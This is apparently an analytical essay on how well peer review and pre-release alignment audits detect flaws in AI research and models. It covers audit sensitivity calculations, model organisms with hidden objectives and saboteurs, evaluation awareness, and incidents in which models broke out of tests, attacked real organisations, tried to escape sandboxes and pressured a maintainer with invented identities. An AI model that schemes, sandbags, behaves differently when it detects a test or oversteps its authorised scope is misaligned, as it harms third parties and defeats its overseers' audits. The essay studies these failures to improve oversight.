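These numbers are very rough because each group had only four people. The reviewers also had only an hour, much less than a laboratory would spend on a release decision, and some of the other problems they reported may have been real. The second group had both the AI auditor and the records, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. On the other hand, each planted error misreported something in the code or the logs, so a reviewer who looked in the right place could prove it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that are harder to settle, because reviewers can't use logs to show that an honest experiment has little bearing on a future model.

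Good research records do seem to help auditors find errors. In a second test by Queen and colleagues, AI auditors checked 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, half of which the team had altered. On a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, the auditors scored 0.965 out of 1 with the research records and 0.268 with the report alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a similar result from Luo and colleagues, whose auditors judged 53.7% of cases correctly from the manuscript alone and 81.5% when they also had materials from the research process. The cases were balanced between sound and flawed work, so 53.7% is little better than guessing. In a real run, an auditor also helped Queen and colleagues discover that their agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid.

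AI reviewers can find many planted errors without human help. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the best system caught 71% of the errors in a set of astrophysics papers, while a different system did best on a set of machine-learning papers, catching 81%. Two open models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% in either field, so a laboratory would need to test its own reviewer before relying on it.

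In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. Different systems missed different errors, which is an encouraging sign that their failures are not fully correlated. A laboratory that used copies of one model both to do the research and to review it would lose much of the benefit of using different systems.

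The seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were all omissions, which he made by deleting information from the paper. In the star-classification test, AI auditors also missed the deletion of a warning from another research agent's report. The warning disclosed that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. Omissions are a particular concern in a safety assessment, because the worst flaw may be a dangerous behaviour that nobody tested for.

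Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The errors that remain after an agent is trained on human approval are those that people tend to overlook, but errors that a team inserts by hand or with a language model have not been selected in this way. If reviewers miss most planted flaws, that is strong evidence against relying on those reviewers, while catching most of the flaws would be weaker evidence for relying on them.

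### Finished projects and disagreement among experts

Completed research can provide known answers to test against, without anyone planting a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from a finished project and comparing their next steps with the human team's. They also propose having non-experts review work in a field where experts know the answer, to see whether AI assistance closes the gap between the two groups. The non-experts would stand in for alignment researchers facing work they can't understand.

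The experiment in which agents wrote papers on the same questions as two unpublished conference submissions was partly a test of this kind, but its reviewers already knew the questions well. It would be useful to give such papers to equally qualified reviewers who had never worked on the questions and see whether they also rejected them. If they accepted many of the papers, that would be direct evidence that ordinary review misses such errors.

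Finished projects are useful only if the agent hasn't already seen the results, and this can be hard to establish. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* noticed that the study listed a paper from December 2025 as one that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised, although Anthropic had released that model in October.

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still measure how often experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research proposals generated with Claude Opus 4.6. For each research question, four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers.

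Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading a proposal, which discussion could fix, and some was about whether a technique would work.

If one of two proposals is better, then whenever two researchers disagree, one of them is wrong. Agreement of 53% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 23.5%, and agreement of 68% implies at least 16%. Researchers who shared a mistaken belief could agree every time and always be wrong, so high agreement would not rule out the systematic errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Low agreement is stronger evidence of error, although some pairs of proposals may be about equally good.

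AI systems did not do better. Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were especially clear, with estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, and its score rose to 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. Most other models were close to chance, though the benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with humans. A model that reached 77% would have learned to predict what safety researchers prefer, including any mistakes they share.

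## What a clean alignment audit shows

A laboratory with a finished model has to decide whether to release it. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from an alignment audit, a structured investigation of the model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviour. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the accompanying *System Card* (2026) reported that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties". How reassuring such a result is depends on how often the same audit would come out clean for a model that had a dangerous goal.

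### Sensitivity and false alarms

An audit works like a medical screening test, and two numbers describe how good it is. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed models that it flags as flawed. Its false alarm rate is the share of sound models that it flags by mistake. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives

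P(flawed | clean audit) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P(flawed | flag) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

Suppose p is 10%, s is 50% and f is 5%, and imagine 1,000 such models. A hundred of them are flawed, and the audit flags 50 of these and passes 50. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound models and passes the other 855. Of the 905 models that pass, 50 are flawed, so a clean audit lowers the probability of a dangerous goal from 10% to about 5.5%. Of the 95 flagged models, 50 are flawed, so a flag raises the probability to about 53%.

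With these figures, the audit is much more useful when it finds a problem than when it finds none. Finding a problem raises the probability of a flaw to 53%, which would stop almost any release. A clean result lowers it only to 5.5%, more than half the laboratory's initial estimate of 10%. If the sensitivity were 90%, only 10 of 865 models with clean results would be flawed, or about 1.2%. A laboratory that starts at 10% and has set its limit at 1% would need a sensitivity of about 91%.

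The 10% starting probability is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. A laboratory that starts at 1% ends up at about 0.5% after a clean audit with 50% sensitivity. A flag raises its estimate to only about 9%, so most of its flags would be false alarms, and the laboratory may be tempted to dismiss a real warning as another one.

Repeating an audit adds little evidence if every run misses the same flaws. Two independent clean audits with 50% sensitivity would lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 3%. If the method always misses the same half of possible flaws, the first clean audit lowers the probability to 5.5%, and it stays there however many times the laboratory repeats the audit.

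### Early tests on planted flaws

To estimate sensitivity, researchers again plant known flaws, this time by training a model to have one. They give this model, called a model organism, to auditors who don't know what the flaw is.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit 52 fictional errors in the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. One such error was giving high marks to any recipe that contained chocolate. The team also trained the model not to admit doing this. Four other teams then investigated the model, and three worked out the hidden objective. The fastest success took a single researcher 90 minutes.

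The three successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the grader's errors. The fourth team, which had no access to that data, failed. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from this, partly because a real flaw may have no short set of documents that explains it. Three successes in four also don't imply that audits have 75% sensitivity, because all four teams examined the same flaw in the same model. The teams knew that something was wrong, and the game included no sound model that they could have flagged by mistake.

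In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported an audit test that included benign models (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work and trained three saboteurs that would damage that work by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of the three saboteurs and two benign models. A researcher who normally takes part in Anthropic's release audits had two hours to judge all five.

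The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models, though he had some suspicions about the benign models that he would have followed up in a real audit. The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The saboteurs also stood out less because the benign models in the test misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The agent would have succeeded without help if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

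This is good evidence that Anthropic's audit would catch a model that sabotaged the company openly. It is little evidence of the audit's sensitivity to other flaws, and three successes are a small sample even for open sabotage. An audit with a sensitivity of only 37% would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 90%, auditors would have to catch 29 independent flaws in a row.

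False alarms have received less attention, but they can be a serious problem, because if auditors flag nearly every sound model, a flag is almost no evidence of a flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors were given five models, two of which hid part of their ability in tests. In the first round, the auditors flagged all three sound models and missed one of the flawed ones. The opposing team had designed the sound models to look suspicious, however, and five models are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate.

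### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test so far. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from disclosing it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

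The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. It questioned each target model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) of its own, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at every model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported about 37% when they announced the benchmark in March 2026. The three best tools raised the success rate to 51.6–58.0%. Each had another AI model write a wide variety of prompts for the target and returned all the answers to the agent. Tools for reading the target's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but, on average, did worse than chat with models given the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group of models, the average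 success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

The table shows what a clean audit and a flag would mean if these success rates were a real audit's sensitivity. It keeps the starting probability of 10% and the false alarm rate of 5%.

| Sensitivity | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a dangerous goal after a clean audit | Chance after a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | Hardest group of models, average of all tools | 8.3% | 33% |
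| 36% | All models, chat alone | 7.0% | 44% |
| 50% | The worked example | 5.5% | 53% |
| 58% | All models, best tool | 4.7% | 56% |
| 90% | The worked example with a better audit | 1.2% | 67% |

The success rates are only a rough guide to sensitivity. They may be too high, because the agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and had ten chances to name it. An auditor who listed ten possible faults for every model would also flag all the sound ones, and the benchmark contains no sound models, so it can't measure these false alarms. The rates may also be too low, because Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the models a laboratory would use for a release audit, worked without human help, and had to name the particular behaviour, whereas a real auditor might only need to notice that something was wrong.

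The averages also hide large differences between flaws. Using chat alone, the agent identified a model's unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but on one of the models trained to oppose AI regulation, it identified the flaw in only 1 of 16. Repeating the chat audit would therefore do little to help detect the second flaw. Changing the method would help much more, since two of the best tools each found it in 15 of 16 attempts.

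Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced clear evidence of the hidden behaviour when the researchers examined their output directly, yet the agent did no better with them. Often it barely used them, and it never tried one useful tool in two thirds of the attempts where that tool was available. Other tools misled the agent. One altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but misread it. For example, it had summaries describing a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and concluded that the model was sycophantic.

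The automated agent in the saboteur test failed similarly. It found the evidence but lost it in the summary. Better tools for looking inside models would not fix this. Drawing a conclusion from a lot of mixed evidence is the kind of task that Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to do badly without anyone noticing. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may close part of the gap, but a laboratory would have to measure the gap again for each new auditor.

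### Flaws that an audit never triggers

Anthropic has also tested the audit process it uses in practice. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to a limited group of customers in April, reports four such tests. According to the report, the audits caught the flawed models in the first three tests but missed the one in the latest.

The earlier successes include the 2025 auditing game and the saboteur test, so they are not additional evidence. Two other results are new. The automated part of the audit, without human help, identified 7 out of 10 models that Anthropic had instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming on research, which is among the behaviours that worry Anthropic most. Anthropic had also made four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 subtly misaligned using realistic variants of its normal training process,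 and the same automated method rated them as less well aligned than comparable models. A brief human review found seriously deceptive behaviour in all four, but also milder problems in all four comparison models.

In the latest exercise, the model inserted faults into computer code, but only in circumstances that did not arise in the audit, so the audit found nothing. Anthropic had chosen a behaviour that would be hard for an audit to detect, though it had not trained the model to deny it. Anthropic's separate monitoring of models in use detected the behaviour, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data that had produced it. A laboratory with these safeguards might still have caught the problem, but an outside reader who saw only the audit would have seen a clean result.

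Anthropic explains the failure by distinguishing two kinds of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model has broadly the same bad goal in most situations, while a model with context-dependent misalignment behaves well nearly everywhere and badly in a few narrow circumstances. Coherent misalignment gives auditors many more chances to notice a problem. Anthropic also considers it more dangerous, because the model could act on its best opportunities and combine many small actions. On this view, audits are more sensitive to the more dangerous kind. However, Anthropic acknowledges that training penalises open misbehaviour, so a model that still has a coherent bad goal after training is more likely to pursue it carefully.

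An audit can easily miss rare behaviour. If a flaw appears at random in a fraction q of the audit's conversations, and the auditor always recognises it, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 2,100 conversations, as in the saboteur test, an auditor would have about an 88% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, the chance is only about 19%, yet a million conversations with users would produce about a hundred cases. If the audit never creates the circumstances that trigger the behaviour, q is zero, and a larger audit of the same kind won't find it either.

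In addition to the audit, Anthropic therefore reviews how its staff use the model before release, monitors training and limits the damage that a model could do. It judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models, even though the model was, by almost every measure, the best aligned it had released. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. If an audit halves the probability of a bad goal while the model's greater abilities triple the harm it could do, the expected harm rises by 50%.

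### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that a flawed model behaves in the audit as it would in use. That may be false if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness has already prevented an outside organisation from reaching a conclusion.

Apollo Research, which tests models for alignment problems, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in February, summarises the testing in text that Apollo helped to write. In preliminary tests Apollo saw no extreme misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long. It asked readers not to treat its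 testing as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

In the worked example's terms, Apollo was saying that a flawed model might have been about as likely to pass as a sound one. If so, a clean result would leave the probability at 10%. Apollo avoided giving readers false reassurance by declining to report a pass.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model, Opus 4.6, over three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of the test conversations, compared with about 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the Institute showed it two conversations and asked which came from a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 50% for guessing. How often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor measure of how often it recognises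 a test.

An earlier Institute study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), helps explain how models can tell they are being tested. The researchers tested GPT-5 and three Claude models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage the work, and found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few conversations, but every one the researchers checked was a false alarm.

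Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by the test environment, such as a simulated computer that gives implausible replies, and suspicion caused by the task itself. They built a more realistic simulation of a coding tool and ran ordinary tasks in it. The best of the three Claude models could tell these runs from the Institute's real use of the tool only 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance. When the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models recognised the test much more often, and their output often mentioned how sensitive the situation was.

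Better simulations can reduce the first problem, but the second may be unavoidable, because a test of high-stakes behaviour has to present a high-stakes situation, and such situations are rare in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues note that this would matter less if models did the same tasks in real use, because they would be just as suspicious there and the test would still be representative. Models may do more of these tasks in real use as laboratories give them more real alignment research.

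Evaluation awareness is common among leading models and seems to be growing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. Each model's score is how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. The models were also asked to look for tests, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on how well they would detect them unprompted.

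The ability weakens an audit only if a flawed model acts on it, which Li and colleagues did not measure. Suppose an audit would have 90% sensitivity if no model recognised it, but half of all flawed models do recognise it and behave well throughout. The sensitivity falls to 45%, and a clean audit lowers the probability that the model is flawed from 10% to 6.0% instead of 1.2%. Li and colleagues also point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it believes its actions there have no consequences, which would raise the false alarm rate.

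Anthropic has tried to measure the effect directly by suppressing the internal activity associated with a model suspecting that it is being tested. When it did this to Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic did not use the method in its most realistic tests, and it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a hidden flaw. It puts more weight on records of real use by its own staff, where there is no test to recognise. Those records cover fewer extreme situations than an audit does, and a rare, serious flaw would be most likely to appear in such situations.

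### Planted and natural flaws

Audits have sometimes missed misbehaviour that was later discovered in real use, but such cases show only that audits' sensitivity is below 100%. Calculating a detection rate from them would require knowing how many flaws are still hidden. Researchers can measure a detection rate using planted flaws, but these may be easier or harder to find than the flaws that ordinary training produces.

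There are good reasons to think planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, while a natural flaw may be more diffuse. The training can also leave clues in what a model says. Some of the sabotaging models stated their intentions in their private reasoning, and Treutlein and colleagues suspect that more realistic ones might not. Auditors in these experiments also keep looking because they know that some of the models are probably flawed.

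But people who plant a flaw often want it to be hard to find. They choose a behaviour that auditors are likely to miss, or train the model not to confess, and ordinary training may do neither. Taylor and colleagues think their models may have been harder to detect than models that become flawed by accident, because a model that worked out its own strategy might reveal it while reasoning. Of these cases, the four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 are the closest to natural flaws, and Anthropic's audit singled out all four. But they came from one study of an older model, and Anthropic warns that the findings may not apply to a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

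Developers fix the problems their audits find, so the flaws that remain tend to be those the audits miss. The same kind of selection may make real errors in research harder to find than planted ones. In an invented example, 100 models each have one natural flaw, 70 of them conspicuous and 30 obscure. An audit catches 90% of the conspicuous flaws and 10% of the obscure ones, so its sensitivity is 66%. Once the developer fixes the flaws the audit caught, 7 conspicuous and 27 obscure ones remain. A second audit of the same kind would catch about 9 of these 34, a sensitivity of about 26%. A developer who tested the audit on newly planted flaws in the original proportions would still measure 66%, and would be far too confident in a clean result from the second audit.

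## Whether failed audits are a reason to give up on testing

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during tests. Whether such incidents justify moving money from testing to another approach depends on what kind of failure they were. People use "failed audit" for several different outcomes, and most of them are not evidence that audits overlook dangerous models.

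Auditors may find nothing wrong with a model that has a dangerous flaw. They may be unable to reach any conclusion, as Apollo Research was with Claude Opus 4.6. They may find a flaw that the developer cannot remove, or one that leads the developer to stop the release.

A missed flaw shows that the audit is less sensitive than its users thought. An inconclusive audit leaves the estimate of risk unchanged, and does no harm unless someone under deadline treats it as a clean result. When auditors find a flaw that developers cannot remove, the audit has worked, and the failure is in the training methods. Stopping a release because of such a flaw is a sensible response to the audit. Counting all of these outcomes as failures of testing would give the worst rating to the laboratory that tested hardest and acted on the results.

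### A release that testing stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The tests worked here. They exposed a dangerous tendency before the model's release, and the company gave up the launch as a result. The failure was in the training, which should have made the model stay within its limits. A mathematical verifier would not have allowed the launch either, since a system that violates its specification cannot be proved to meet it.

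The episode is therefore evidence about alignment methods, but fairly weak evidence, because one shelved release is as consistent with slow progress as with a stall. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195*, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI removed the fault, contained it with tighter restrictions or accepted what remained of it. A series of cancelled releases would be clearer evidence of a stall, if each new model showed the same fault despite more work on it.

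### Four incidents that Anthropic's audits did not predict

The clearest miss is Anthropic's. On 30 July the company disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth and examined the first three in depth.

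In each exercise the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. It was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error left it connected. The same outside company had built all four exercises. Claude Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities and which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 each broke into systems unrelated to the exercise.

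Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its first search for incidents, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, also missed a set that included the fourth incident. Anthropic found those transcripts in August, while collecting material for an outside investigator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

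The fourth incident dated from January, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. The flaw had appeared during testing, but nobody had noticed it. Better reading of transcripts can fix this problem, which is different from an audit that never triggers a flaw.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later tested this explanation and came to doubt it, especially for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

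The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from using that route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

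Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

One experiment suggests why shorter tests might give no warning. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when it was reminded, just before its next action, to deal only with the systems named in the task. It stopped in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. The incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Instructions are always recent in a short test, so a model may follow them there and still ignore them on a long job. Anthropic is now extending its evaluations to runs of thousands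 of turns.

A single well-behaved run can also mislead auditors. In one run, the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Mild biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for recent models, but it did not become more common during training, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. The amount of biased reasoning also does not explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on a test of biased reasoning where 10 is the worst score. This was slightly better than most older Claude models, even though they did much less harm in simulated versions of the incident.

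Anthropic did identify one decision that probably contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The tests may have detected a real difference, but they were too imprecise to show that it mattered.

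### The independent investigation

Most of these findings come from Anthropic itself, which relied heavily on AI graders to classify transcripts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

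As of early November 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. Two other METR documents are easy to confuse with them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. They worked only from that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. The other document, METR's 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, is separate from the investigation of the incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

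METR is now better placed to check Anthropic's account than it was for the August report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors since October. METR can publish on incidents without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

### The argument for giving up on testing

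The case for abandoning empirical verification after incidents like these has four premises:

1. Audits have missed serious misbehaviour.
2. The misses will become more frequent or more harmful as models grow more capable.
3. Better audits cannot close the gap.
4. There is an alternative that would do better.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. The incidents bear most directly on the first, and people who find the whole argument convincing may be accepting the other three because the first is well supported.

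### How much the misses show

In response to the first premise, Anthropic says the incidents involved known kinds of misalignment. In April it had reported that Mythos Preview sometimes took misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. Another model, Claude Fable 5, had justified price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical.

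Developers who know what kind of flaw a model has can train against it. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with an average biased-reasoning score of about 5.2 and continued its training with a wider range of alignment exercises. The score fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But a laboratory deciding on a release also needs to know how bad the behaviour can get. In the April judgement, which concerned an earlier model, the laboratory observed a flaw and still underrated it, so some of the error was in the overall safety assessment rather than in the tests.

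A fifth case makes the flaw look more serious. In July the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 when the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The Institute found that the model often carried on even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. In Anthropic's own replays of the software-package incident, a clear statement of this sort had mostly stopped it.

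Others reply that proper isolation would have prevented the harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. Anthropic also believes none of the four would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is probably true, and isolation is much easier to check than a model's motives. But isolation would have left the model's tendencies unchanged, and a clean audit would have been just as misleading about them. Many jobs people want agents to do also require internet access.

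A laboratory can add monitoring where it can't isolate the model. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of the first three incidents. Those it had recently built to block escapes from test environments caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, since it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. This monitor took into account the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The bias behind the attack had also weakened the monitor, so the monitor was not a safeguard independent of the model's own judgement.

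The first premise survives these replies, but what follows from it is mainly a lower estimate of sensitivity. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, shows roughly how much lower. If every value of the sensitivity seems equally likely at the start, and auditors then catch k out of n flawed models, the best estimate is

s = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

Anthropic's audits caught the flawed models in three of the four exercises it reported in April. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record, then gives an estimate of 4/6, or 67%, for the chance that an audit catches a flawed model. If the incidents count as one further miss, the estimate falls to 4/7, or 57%. If each of the four models involved counts as a separate miss, it falls to 4/10, or 40%, though this count is harsh because one model was an early version and another was for internal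 research.

| How the incidents count | Estimated sensitivity | Chance of a dangerous goal after a clean audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not counted | 67% | 3.8% |
| One miss | 57% | 4.8% |
| Four misses | 40% | 6.6% |

The last column again uses a starting probability of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The figures are only a rough guide to the size of the change, because the rule treats all flaws as equally hard to find, and they aren't. Even on the harshest count, a clean audit still lowers the probability by about a third. None of the three estimates is good enough for a laboratory with a limit of 1%, but that was already true before the incidents.

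### Whether misses grow with capability

Anthropic expects auditing to become harder. More capable models may evade its monitors or behave better when they recognise a test, and their actions may become too sophisticated to simulate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari notes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models may also know more about how people monitor them than researchers think.

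In the experiments that followed the incidents, misbehaviour did not rise steadily with capability. Anthropic used its automated auditing system to build a simulated hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted scope. It also built software and data tasks that a model could not complete without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to stay in. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

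| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to escape the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 does far worse than the other models in the hacking exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The decline in attempts to escape the sandbox is more convincing. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because the automated auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use.

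These are also rates of misbehaviour, whereas the premise concerns how often audits fail to detect it. A model with a lower rate may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognising tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour in a real environment could be better than these figures suggest, if they would have stopped once they concluded that it was real. It could also be worse, if they behaved well in the other runs only because they suspected a test.

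The same uncertainty affects the case from the UK AI Security Institute. When Anthropic replayed it from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Improved training would mean the flaw is shrinking, but if the models were responding to the test, the flaw may be as large as ever and the tests have become less sensitive to it.

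The second premise can hold even if audits do not become less sensitive, because each problem an audit misses does more harm when the model can do more. This is the stronger case for the premise, because models are clearly gaining abilities and access, while the evidence on whether audits are getting worse is mixed.

### Whether better audits can close the gap

The 2026 incidents give the third premise the least support. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When it built one, using the kind of auditing system it already used before every release, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The behaviour was common and conspicuous once someone had thought of the right test, and at that rate the chance of seeing no such action in three runs is about 0.6% (0.18³).

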